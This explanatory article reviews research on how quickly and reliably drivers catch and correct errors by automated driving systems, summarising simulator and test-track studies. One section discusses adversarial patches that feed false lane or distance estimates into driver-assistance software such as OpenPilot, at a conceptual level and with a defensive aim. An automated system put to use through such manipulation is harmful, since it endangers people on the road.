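# Do drivers notice and correct a self-driving car's errors? Human oversight of automated driving, including cars misled by attacks

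## What is a driver supposed to do when the car drives itself?

Driving automation does the work of a driver's hands and feet for long stretches, steering the car and controlling its speed. Its software uses cameras, often with radar or other sensors, to estimate where the lane runs and how far away other vehicles are, then sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Most cars with driving automation still depend on a person to notice the software's mistakes. Such systems are now common. As of July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had one, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

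### Who drives at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association, whose standard J3016 is titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Three of these levels are relevant here.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act when something goes wrong | Example in late 2026 |
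|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (SAE Level 2) | The driver, at all times | The driver, without being asked | BMW Motorway Assistant |
| Conditional automation (SAE Level 3) | The car, within set limits | The driver, when the car asks | Arcfox Alpha S, in a Beijing pilot |
| High automation (SAE Level 4) | The car, within set limits | The car, which must reach a safe stop without human help | Waymo robotaxis |

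Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A driver's duty can therefore change during a trip as one feature turns off and another turns on. The same page gives a rule of thumb for telling the levels apart: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

That rule applies to every Level 2 system, even those that seem more automated. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes after the driver confirms with just a glance. The driver must still keep watching, and at that top speed the car travels 36 metres every second. In its chart for the public, SAE (2022) states that the person must constantly supervise, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed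 to maintain safety.

Product names can obscure the driver's role. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system, and in October 2026 the company renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9", labels that Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes as claims nobody had to verify. J3016 has no such levels, and the labels do not reduce the driver's duty.

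Conditional automation is the first level at which the driver may look away. BMW's version worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and allowed the driver to read emails while staying ready to take over. Conditional automation has nearly disappeared from showrooms now that BMW and Mercedes have both withdrawn their systems, in 2026. electrive attributes the withdrawals to high cost and few usable situations, and *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) adds weak demand as a reason. The Mercedes system had been the only one of its kind for private cars in the United States, according to the title of Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

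China is the exception, but its regulators have approved only two models, both for limited use. According to IT之家's *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (2026), the Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) classes these as validation exercises, not commercial launches. Faster versions are coming, since BYD now has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

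The carmakers that dropped Level 3 replaced it with more ambitious driver assistance. Mercedes now offers a system meant to handle most of a trip from door to door, with the driver responsible throughout. So for now, the typical owner of an automated car has more automation to supervise than before and is still obliged to catch its mistakes.

At Level 4 the obligation goes away. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, describes this level roughly as "System drives, you ride." The table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* shows that an occupant may respond to a request from the car but need not. Fortune (2024) placed Waymo's robotaxis at this level and noted that the company did not sell vehicles to consumers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla hopes to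 bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones.

Automatic emergency braking, a common function that brakes when a collision appears imminent, is not part of this scheme, and a car at any level may have it. SAE International also leaves warnings out of the levels, because a warning does none of the driving and does not change the driver's role.

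### Errors with and without an alert

When automation reaches a limit that its software can recognise, the car can issue a takeover request, an alert asking the driver to resume control. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the term silent failure for errors that bring no such alert. The system has malfunctioned, passed a limit it cannot detect, or misclassified something on the road, and the driver has to discover this unaided. Mole and colleagues also count a failure as effectively silent when the car does give an alert but the driver misses it, for example because the alert is a dashboard icon and the driver is looking elsewhere.

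Mole and colleagues used a driving simulator to make a car with driver assistance on drift towards the edge of the road on a bend. The car followed the bend, which had a radius of 80 metres, until a set moment, when its rate of turning began to differ by a constant amount from the rate needed to follow the road. They suggest the same thing could happen on a real road if the software lost one lane boundary and began to follow some other marking. They graded each failure by its time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody acted. In one version, this was 4.7 seconds.

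*Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that ran off an Alabama highway, killing a 29-year-old woman. Tesla's own data show that driver assistance was on. That alone does not establish whether the automation caused the car to leave the road, or whether anyone had time to prevent it.

### Four steps to a correction

Human correction means noticing a wrong manoeuvre and acting in time to prevent harm. Splitting this into four steps is useful because a driver can get three right and still leave the road.

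The driver first has to see the deviation. A driver looking at a phone will miss the drift on the bend, but even an attentive driver can see little of it at first. If the error in the rate of turning is constant, the sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of the time, so halfway through the 4.7 seconds the car has covered only about a quarter of the distance to the edge.

The driver must then judge that the movement is an error. A slightly wide line through a bend may be normal for an automated car. Research on braking gives some idea of how drivers make this judgment. In earlier work that Mole and colleagues review, drivers took longer to react when automatic speed control failed silently than when they were driving themselves. Modellers could reproduce the delay by assuming either that the driver gathers evidence of a problem more slowly or that the driver discounts the motion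 expected from the automation. On the second account, a driver who trusts the car to return to the middle of the lane will not treat the first half-metre of drift as evidence of a problem.

A driver who notices an error must still decide to act. Drivers may be fairly sure that the car is too close to the edge and still wait a moment to see whether it recovers, as it usually does. Waiting is more tempting when the drift is gentle, and drivers generally respond later to less urgent failures.

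Last, the driver has to steer or brake adequately. Too little steering leaves the car heading for the edge of the road, and too much can send it across the bend into oncoming traffic. Braking alone gives the driver more time but does not change where the car is pointing. In one of the earlier experiments that Mole and colleagues cite, the largest steering angle was about 15 percent greater among drivers with an extra mental task than among drivers without one. In another, steering could take considerably longer to settle than drivers took to first react.

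A takeover request does much of the first two steps for the driver, since the alert signals that something needs attention. In a silent failure, the driver must do all four. This is also why the levels matter so much. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching when the drift begins, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to be reading and might not look up until a silent failure had fully played out.

### The time available

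Two quantities decide whether the correction comes soon enough. Response time runs from the start of the error to the driver's first corrective action. The time budget runs from the start of the error until harm can no longer be avoided, which on the bend means until the car reaches the edge. The basic condition is:

response time + time the manoeuvre needs < time budget

The correction itself takes time. Suppose the driver on the bend turns the car back exactly as sharply as it had been turning off course. Simple geometry, ignoring the time it takes to move the wheel, shows that the driver has to begin within about 3.3 of the 4.7 seconds, because the manoeuvre takes the remaining 1.4. A driver who starts later will cross the edge while steering away from it. A sharper turn takes less time but is more likely to overshoot. The real margin is smaller, because the simulated car was a single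 point with no width, and the outer wheels of an actual car would reach the edge sooner.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a forward collision warning that sounds when the time to collision falls to the driver's reaction time plus the time needed to stop. They assumed a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and calculated stopping time as speed divided by braking deceleration. At 50 miles per hour, with a firm deceleration of 5 metres per second squared (a figure chosen here for illustration), stopping takes about 4.5 seconds, so the warning would have to sound about 7 seconds before the collision.

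Whether a response is quick enough therefore depends on how fast the car is drifting and how wide the road is. Drivers in laboratory studies often react to an obvious steering failure within one or two seconds. Two seconds is ample in a slow drift on a wide road but may be too long in a fast drift on a narrow one. Mole and colleagues therefore measured the time to lane crossing that remained when the driver took over, which is the initial time minus the response time. They also warn against relying on averages, because if the average driver leaves a second to spare, many others may leave none.

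### When someone has misled the car

So far the drift on the bend has been an ordinary fault, but an attacker could also cause it deliberately. A misled car is one whose automation acts on false information from an attacker. The software may be working exactly as designed and still steer the car wrongly, because its information about the road is false.

The car's error depends on which information is false. If it misjudges the lane, it steers towards the edge or into the next lane. If it takes the vehicle ahead to be further away than it is, it keeps its speed or accelerates when it should slow down. If it takes that vehicle to be closer than it is, it may brake for no reason. If it misreads a speed sign, it may drive too fast or too slowly for the road. Chen and colleagues trace how a wrong lane or distance estimate affects OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system with more than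 10,000 users. The estimate passes from the software that interprets the camera image to the software that controls the car, which then moves the car wrongly.

The driver sees only that movement. The false estimate is inside the software, and any picture of the lane on the dashboard will normally be based on the same estimate. On the bend, a car misled by an attack looks to the driver just like one that has followed the wrong marking by accident. The same four steps and time condition apply to both.

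Automatic emergency braking may not help the driver equally in every car. Chen and colleagues note that in some cars it relies on the same estimates as the rest of the system, so false information can degrade it too. In others it has a separate sensor, and in some it is switched off while driver assistance is on.

### Is the driver a real safeguard?

Researchers who study attacks on automated cars commonly report how far a car strays from its lane or how often it collides. One objection is that these figures overstate the danger because they leave out the driver, who is supposed to intervene. Level 2 systems rely on a driver, so a test without one examines only part of what keeps the car on the road. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attack studies largely overlook both driver intervention and the car's built-in safety functions. In their simulations, human intervention and basic safety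 functions could prevent accidents better than some mitigation methods based on machine learning.

The opposing view is that drivers are a weak safeguard, and that a design relying on them has not dealt with the danger. Experimental support comes from Mole and colleagues, whose statistical model, fitted to the responses of people in a simulator, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible silent failures. The participants knew they had to keep the car on the road, and they faced repeated failures, which gave them far more practice than an ordinary commuter gets.

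The two papers disagree less than the two positions do. Chen and colleagues also found that sideways errors remained hard to prevent, although highly alert drivers did notably better, and Mole and colleagues' results don't imply that drivers are useless. Much of the disagreement concerns what to assume about the driver. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated driver a fixed reaction time of 2.5 seconds in most runs and varied it in others. Mole and colleagues insist on accounting for the full range of responses, which differ between people and within the same person from one failure to the next. Using a fixed delay that starts as soon as the car gets too close to a line also means assuming that the driver is looking, recognises the error and chooses to act, which are the steps that critics of the human safeguard doubt most.

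## How quickly do drivers correct an error that comes without warning?

In a simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, attentive, well-practised drivers took roughly one second to respond to a sharp steering error and nearly three seconds to respond to a gentle one. The researchers describe the experiment as the first structured test of how people detect and correct steering failures that come without warning. Ordinary drivers would probably respond more slowly, mainly because the participants knew that every trial would contain an error. Surprise seems to add about a second, although the evidence for that number is indirect.

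### Twenty drivers and 28 steering failures

Mole and colleagues recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, and gave each 192 trials of 15 seconds. Each time, the simulated car drove itself at about 18 miles per hour along a short straight and into the 80-metre bend, on a road 3 metres wide. Its steering went wrong between 5 and 9 seconds into the trial. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took control by pulling a paddle behind it.

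The experiment used 28 versions of the failure. Four recurred throughout, with time budgets of about 2.2, 4.7, 7.1 and 9.6 seconds. In the sharpest, the car stopped turning and went straight on, while in the gentlest it would still have been on the road when the trial ended, even without any correction. The researchers added 24 others that varied in severity, starting moment and direction, because people learn to anticipate failures they see repeatedly.

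In half of the trials, participants also did a listening task. They listened to a stream of spoken letters, pressed a button with a thumb whenever they heard a target letter, and reported at the end how many they had counted. They could do this with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so slower reactions would point to mental load.

### The margin left at takeover

Mole and colleagues scored each response by its margin, meaning the time to lane crossing still left at takeover (the time budget minus the response time). They fitted a statistical model to these margins. Leaving out one negligible term, its average prediction comes down to this, with everything in seconds:

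margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget − 0.10 (only with the listening task)

For a time budget of 2 seconds, the margin is 0.33 + 0.72 = 1.05 seconds, so the average driver responds after 0.95 seconds. For a budget of 5 seconds, the margin is 0.33 + 1.80 = 2.13 seconds, so the average driver responds after 2.87 seconds. The listening task shortens each margin by a tenth of a second.

The 0.36 estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.41. The effect of mental load is less certain and could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 seconds. The formula also shouldn't be applied far beyond the failures that people faced in the experiment. For a budget of half a second, it gives a margin of 0.51 seconds, which is more than the time available. Even the 2-second budget in the example is slightly shorter than the one in the sharpest failure tested.

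The margin has to include time for the correction itself. Participants reached their largest steering angle an average of 0.64 seconds after taking over. They steered harder when less time remained, with a steering angle about 80 percent larger when the margin was half as long.

Under the mental load of the listening task, participants also steered about 12 percent less at the same margin. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment in which distracted drivers turned the wheel about 15 percent further. Mole and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis did not account for distracted drivers responding later, which may have meant they needed a bigger correction. If so, a driver under mental load both starts later and steers too weakly for the situation.

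### Why gentler errors get slower responses

For each extra second in the time budget, participants took 0.64 seconds longer to respond and kept the other 0.36 seconds as margin. This puts them between a driver who always reacts after a fixed delay, who would keep the whole extra second, and one who always waits until the car is, say, one second from the edge, who would keep none of it.

Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to accumulated perceptual error. On this account, the brain adds up evidence of a deviation over time, and the driver acts when the total is large enough. The driver therefore doesn't respond at the first sign of a deviation, or whenever it reaches a set size. A small error takes longer to prompt a response than a large one, but the situation is also less urgent when the driver responds.

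A calculation from the formula supports part of this. Sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of time, so a driver with a 2-second budget would take over when the car has covered about 23 percent of the distance to the edge, and a driver with a 5-second budget at about 33 percent. Drivers therefore let a slow drift go further, which rules out the simplest alternative, that they act once the car is a fixed distance off its line. However, Mole and colleagues did not fit an accumulation model to their steering data, and it is still unclear exactly which visual signal drivers would be adding up.

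For braking, the account exists as a worked-out model. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, start from looming, the way the image of a vehicle ahead expands as the gap closes. The rate of expansion divided by the size of the image is approximately one over the time to collision, so it rises steeply as a crash approaches. Evidence for braking then builds up as follows:

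rate of change of evidence = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + random noise

The driver brakes when the evidence reaches 1. The constant k is the weight given to the unexpected looming, and m stands for everything else that affects the decision to brake.

To test the model, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had 49 people follow a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. In the first drive the car had ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, so the driver had to brake whenever the van did. In the second it had adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep its distance. The third and sixth times the van braked, the adaptive system failed to slow the car and gave no warning. Drivers braked sooner when the van slowed harder, as the model predicts, and braked later with the adaptive system than with the ordinary one.

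The extra delay could come from either of two terms in the equation. Drivers who count on the adaptive system to brake have a higher expected looming, and drivers made less alert by monitoring have a lower k, which fell from 4.8 to 1.6 in the fitted model. Lowering k matched the spread of responses better, but raising the expected looming predicted the average delay without any refitting, which is arguably more impressive. Of the 49 drivers, 27 also said they had noticed the failure because the car did not brake as they expected. Both explanations could be true, though the drives lasted only about 25 minutes each, which may be too short for alertness to fade much.

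Nine of the 49 drivers reported afterwards that they had not noticed any failure. Drivers can evidently brake in response to a silent failure as if it were an ordinary traffic event, without realising that the automation has failed.

### The same driver, sometimes fast and sometimes slow

In the experiment on the bend, predicted margins varied considerably around the average. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61 percent of this variation to differences between the same driver's responses and about 35 percent to differences between drivers. Most of the remainder is uncertainty in the model's estimates.

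The four recurring failures help to explain this. Each replay showed the same scene, with the error starting at the same moment, yet the same participant took over earlier in some replays than in others, so the difference must have come from the driver. Lapses of attention could cause it, and so could noise in how drivers accumulate evidence, which is why Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues included a random term in their equation. Mole and colleagues measured the variation but did not identify its cause.

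The variation grows with the time budget. For a typical driver, the standard deviation is about 8 percent of the budget, or roughly 0.4 seconds when the budget is 5 seconds. The listening task raised the standard deviation by about a tenth.

Choosing quick drivers, or training slow ones, would therefore remove only the smaller part of the spread. The percentages for the two parts are uncertain, though. All the participants were young adults at one university, and a sample that included older or less able drivers might well show larger differences between people. Mole and colleagues also note that a small sample can understate those differences.

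### How often the car would leave its lane

Whenever participants took over, they did so before the car reached the edge of the road, and the car left the road afterwards on only nine occasions, or 0.25 percent of trials. Mole and colleagues then used their model to estimate outcomes for a larger population of hypothetical drivers. They counted any takeover with less than half a second to spare as a lane exit, because drivers in the experiment rarely recovered when they took over that late.

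With a 2-second budget, the model predicts that 1.3 percent of failures end outside the lane if the driver has no extra task, and 4.4 percent if the driver is doing the listening task. The rate more than triples with a delay of a tenth of a second. The average driver responds well within 2 seconds in both cases, but mental load makes responses later and more variable, so more unusually slow responses exceed the limit.

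These budgets can be compared with the time a car takes to reach the edge of its lane if it stops turning on a bend and carries straight on. Its sideways drift after *t* seconds is about *v*²*t*²/2*R*, where *v* is its speed and *R* the radius of the bend. On a rural bend with a 500-metre radius, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane reaches the edge in 1.6 seconds. On a motorway bend with a 2,000-metre radius, at 70 miles per hour, it takes 2.7 seconds.

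Mole and colleagues estimate that one more second of delay would send the car out of its lane in more than 75 percent of failures on these two bends. The table, calculated with the formula for a driver without the listening task, shows why.

| Time budget | Average response time | Average margin | Average margin after one more second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s (rural bend) | 0.69 s | 0.91 s | −0.09 s |
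| 2.0 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s | 0.05 s |
| 2.7 s (motorway bend) | 1.40 s | 1.30 s | 0.30 s |
| 5.0 s | 2.87 s | 2.13 s | 1.13 s |

An extra second of delay matters most when the car drifts quickly. On both bends, it reduces the average margin to below the half-second limit, and on the rural bend the average driver takes over after the car has left the lane. With a 5-second budget, the average driver still has more than a second to spare.

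Mole and colleagues call their predictions a best case. The participants had met many failures before, had no traffic to deal with, and kept their eyes on the road because there was little else to look at. Drivers would probably respond more slowly if any of these conditions did not hold.

Other limits of the study could make drivers seem worse at correcting errors than they are. The simulator did not move, so participants could not feel the car change direction, and it made no vehicle sounds. In a real car, either cue might help drivers notice a failure sooner. The model probably also overstates the danger of very gentle drifts, because it assumes that responses keep getting more variable as the time budget grows. The 15-second trials ended too early to show where the variation levels off. On balance, the study's omissions seem more likely to make drivers look better than they are than worse,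 and Mole and colleagues also take this view.

### What surprise adds

Mole and colleagues took the extra second from a meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), not from the experiment on the bend. In studies where people took over twice, they responded on average 1.00 second faster the second time. Most of the takeovers in the meta-analysis followed a takeover request, so the figure comes from a different and generally easier situation. It is also an average over mostly longer responses. It is not known whether surprise adds a full second when drivers have only 1.6 seconds in total.

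Before running their own experiment, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues set their model's parameters using five earlier studies in which the first braking event surprised drivers. The model predicted response times 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer than those they observed in their experiment. They attribute the gap partly to practice, since their participants met one braking van after another. Surprise may not explain the whole gap, because the earlier studies also differed in other ways, such as how hard the vehicle ahead braked. Within the new experiment, participants responded more slowly to the first failure of adaptive cruise control than to the second. With ordinary cruise control, where nobody was relying on the car to brake, repetition made no significant difference.

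Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, came closer to surprising drivers. Their 32 participants sat in a simulated car with driver assistance that drove 8.7 kilometres without a mistake. It then took a bend too fast to stay in its lane within the sideways acceleration that regulations allow such systems, and drifted over the centre line towards an oncoming car. The researchers copied this behaviour from tests of real vehicles. One participant had chosen to steer through the bend by hand. The other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane, about 2.75 seconds before they would have hit the other car, and stayed there for 1.9 seconds on average.

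Of the 31 participants, 29 had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. After the car began to cross the line, participants took an average of 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to begin steering, and a further 0.65 seconds to reach their largest steering angle. Paula and colleagues add these stages together to get a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds.

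That range comes from adding up the confidence limits for three averages, so individual drivers' times must have covered a wider range. Timing also starts when the car crosses the centre line, and the response would be longer if timed from the first deviation. The car issued a warning 0.35 seconds after crossing the line, but the participants reported that they had already seen from the car's position that they needed to act.

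None of these drivers took over while still in the lane, whereas Mole and colleagues' participants always did. Surprise was not the only difference between the studies, as Mole and colleagues' participants also had their hands on the wheel, were travelling at 18 miles per hour and had no other traffic to avoid.

Experience with driver assistance in general did not help Paula and colleagues' participants. The half who had used such systems before, and who read a description of this one's limits before driving, covered 39.8 metres in the oncoming lane on average, against 40.8 metres for the newcomers. Encountering a system's limits first-hand may be more useful. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, from June 2026, two groups faced a system failure on their fifth drive, and the group that had already encountered the system's limits reacted faster. If one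 driver were picked at random from each group, the one with this experience would be faster about 67 percent of the time (confidence interval 51 to 84 percent). Even in the faster group, 15 of the 23 drivers stepped in only after the car had passed the speed limit sign that marked where they should have reacted, and one of them crashed.

An average response time can also describe surprised drivers poorly. Domeyer, Liu and Lee gave people six drives with reliable automation, then had the car fail to stop at a stop sign. Response times fell into two clusters, one early and one late. In such cases, the mean may fall between the clusters, where few drivers responded.

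Paula and colleagues also tested a car that braked hard for no reason while a truck followed behind. A collision warning sounded, but it was false too. The right correction was to press the accelerator, and only 7 of the 32 participants did so before the car stopped, taking about 1.9 seconds. Another seven braked, nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did nothing with their feet. Drivers have years of practice at steering back into a lane but almost none at accelerating through a collision warning, so response times for one type of error may be a poor guide to those for another.

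### Supervising compared with driving

People generally respond faster when they are already driving. Paula and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Neyens in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers responded after 0.69 seconds on average when steering manually and 1.27 seconds with assistance, and response times varied about twice as much with assistance. Paula and colleagues also summarise work by Young and Stanton, in which people braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the automation failed to react to a braking vehicle ahead.

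*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study from May 2026, found an effect in the same direction. When faced with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out, people made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off driver assistance than in manual driving, and they came closer to a collision.

Part of the gap may be physical, because a person who is driving already has both hands on the wheel and is constantly making small corrections. Paula and colleagues' participants took 0.44 seconds to move their hands back to the wheel, which is a large share of the difference that Shen and Neyens found, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. The rest is presumably the time drivers need to notice the problem and decide that the car will not solve it.

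### What the 2.72-second average means

Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Later work often cites this average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, repeats Zhang and colleagues' average and range, so it does not independently confirm them. The review also describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

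We can learn little about silent failures from the average, because only 34 of the 520 conditions involved no takeover request. In comparisons within the same study, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster when they received a request. Across all conditions, though, the mean was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds, against 2.75 seconds with one), probably because studies without a request more often involved driver assistance, where people were supposed to be watching the road already.

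Several other factors had a larger effect than the request. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with a long time budget than with a short one, and 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of listening tasks or demanding mental tasks. This is consistent with the effect of a tenth of a second on the bend, since an effect that small could go undetected across studies with very different methods.

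Zhang and colleagues also distinguish drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers who have time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) offers some support for this. The study's 30 participants watched videos in a simulated car with conditional automation until a voice told them to take over. They pressed the takeover button after 3.12 seconds on average, and the urgency of the situation made no significant difference to that time. But the time from the button press to the first real use of the pedals or steering wheel fell from 5.3 seconds when nothing was wrong ahead to 2.7 seconds when the vehicle in front braked hard.

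Motivation can explain less when a failure is silent, because nobody has told the driver there is anything to respond to. The slower response to gentle errors must then come at least partly from slower detection. So although the fixed 2.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues gave their simulated driver is close to the meta-analytic average, the two numbers mostly concern different tasks.

The studies in the meta-analysis generally calculated their averages only from people who responded, which leaves out those who never did, including drivers who look straight at a hazard and do not act. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate how likely crashes are, because crashes result from extreme responses, not average ones.

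A late alert helps a driver little more than no alert. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in September 2025, reports tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even Mole and colleagues' practised participants, who were watching a simple road with their hands on the wheel, would not have responded reliably in that time.

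### Why larger and more realistic measurements are hard to get

None of this newer work repeats Mole and colleagues' graded steering failures with a larger group, so the formula is still based on 19 people, after the researchers excluded one participant who kept moving the wheel during automated driving. The main obstacle is that a person can be truly surprised only once. Testing surprised drivers on 28 kinds of failure would require a new group for each, whereas practised drivers can give hundreds of responses in an hour. Researchers still give up surprise to collect more responses. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants in a virtual reality simulator repeatedly overtook other traffic in a car that failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit the rider unless they intervened. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position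 from trial to trial, which made the failure harder to anticipate, but participants could still expect it.

Recordings from real roads avoid the problem of practice, but they often don't show when an error began, which researchers know exactly in a simulator. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many interventions by drivers using driver assistance follow no alert from which to time the response. The study therefore times the driver's first action relative to when the system disengaged, which shows how the takeover unfolded but not how long the error had gone unnoticed.

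## Why do drivers who are watching the road sometimes fail to step in?

Some drivers watch a hazard approach and do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 people supervising an automated car hit an obstacle they were looking at. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) attributes these crashes mainly to what the drivers believed about the car.

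A driver who is watching the road may see a hazard but not step in because they wrongly expect the car to handle it. From outside, this can look the same as missing the hazard, since the driver sits still in both cases. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect someone looking away, but it will rate a driver as fully attentive even if they are staring at the obstacle and waiting for the car to respond.

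### Half an hour of good driving, then an obstacle

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car around a rural track at up to 70 km/h, keeping its lane and distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing an obstacle about 3 seconds away, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

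In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them few details and no reminders. All 30 looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at some point, 11 looked away for more than 8 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six people steered, five of them after the braking had begun.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers prepared these 76 drivers better, and a reminder appeared whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual that covered the system's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

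| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

The reminders improved attention. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds, and all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. But crashes were about as common in every group. Among drivers with the same training, nine of 30 crashed with the hands-on-wheel rule and seven of 30 without it. With groups this small, a benefit could easily go undetected. A rough 95 percent interval for the rule's effect, calculated from these counts, runs from a fall of 16 percentage points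 in the crash rate to a rise of 29.

The overall crash rate of 28 percent does not apply directly to public roads. The participants knew they were in a study, a safety driver sat behind them, and a garbage bag is not very frightening. Some who crashed said afterwards that hitting it in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. On the other hand, people under observation usually try to do well, and most of these drivers had recently received training about this danger.

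### What separated the drivers who crashed

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. They noted when each driver first showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They compared these times with how much the drivers said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle.

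The obstacle was briefly visible from a crest before the car ahead hid it again. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching it. But the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel.

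If the high-trust drivers had simply been slower to see the obstacle, their surprise should also have come later, but it did not. This is probably the best evidence that what drivers expect matters separately from what they see. One weakness, which Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may say "I trusted the car" partly to explain why they hit it.

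Poor attention still played some part. Eleven of the 21 drivers who crashed were looking towards the obstacle when it first came into view, but said they had not noticed it or weren't sure whether they had. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise found that 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

Detecting an imminent hazard may be easier than deciding whether to step in. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths before showing them a road scene. The time spent looking away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. However, they only had to press a button and never had to decide whether the car would deal with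 the hazard.

### How good automation produces a worse supervisor

The argument that better automation leaves its supervisor less prepared goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argues that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails, which is harder for someone who does not normally control the process.

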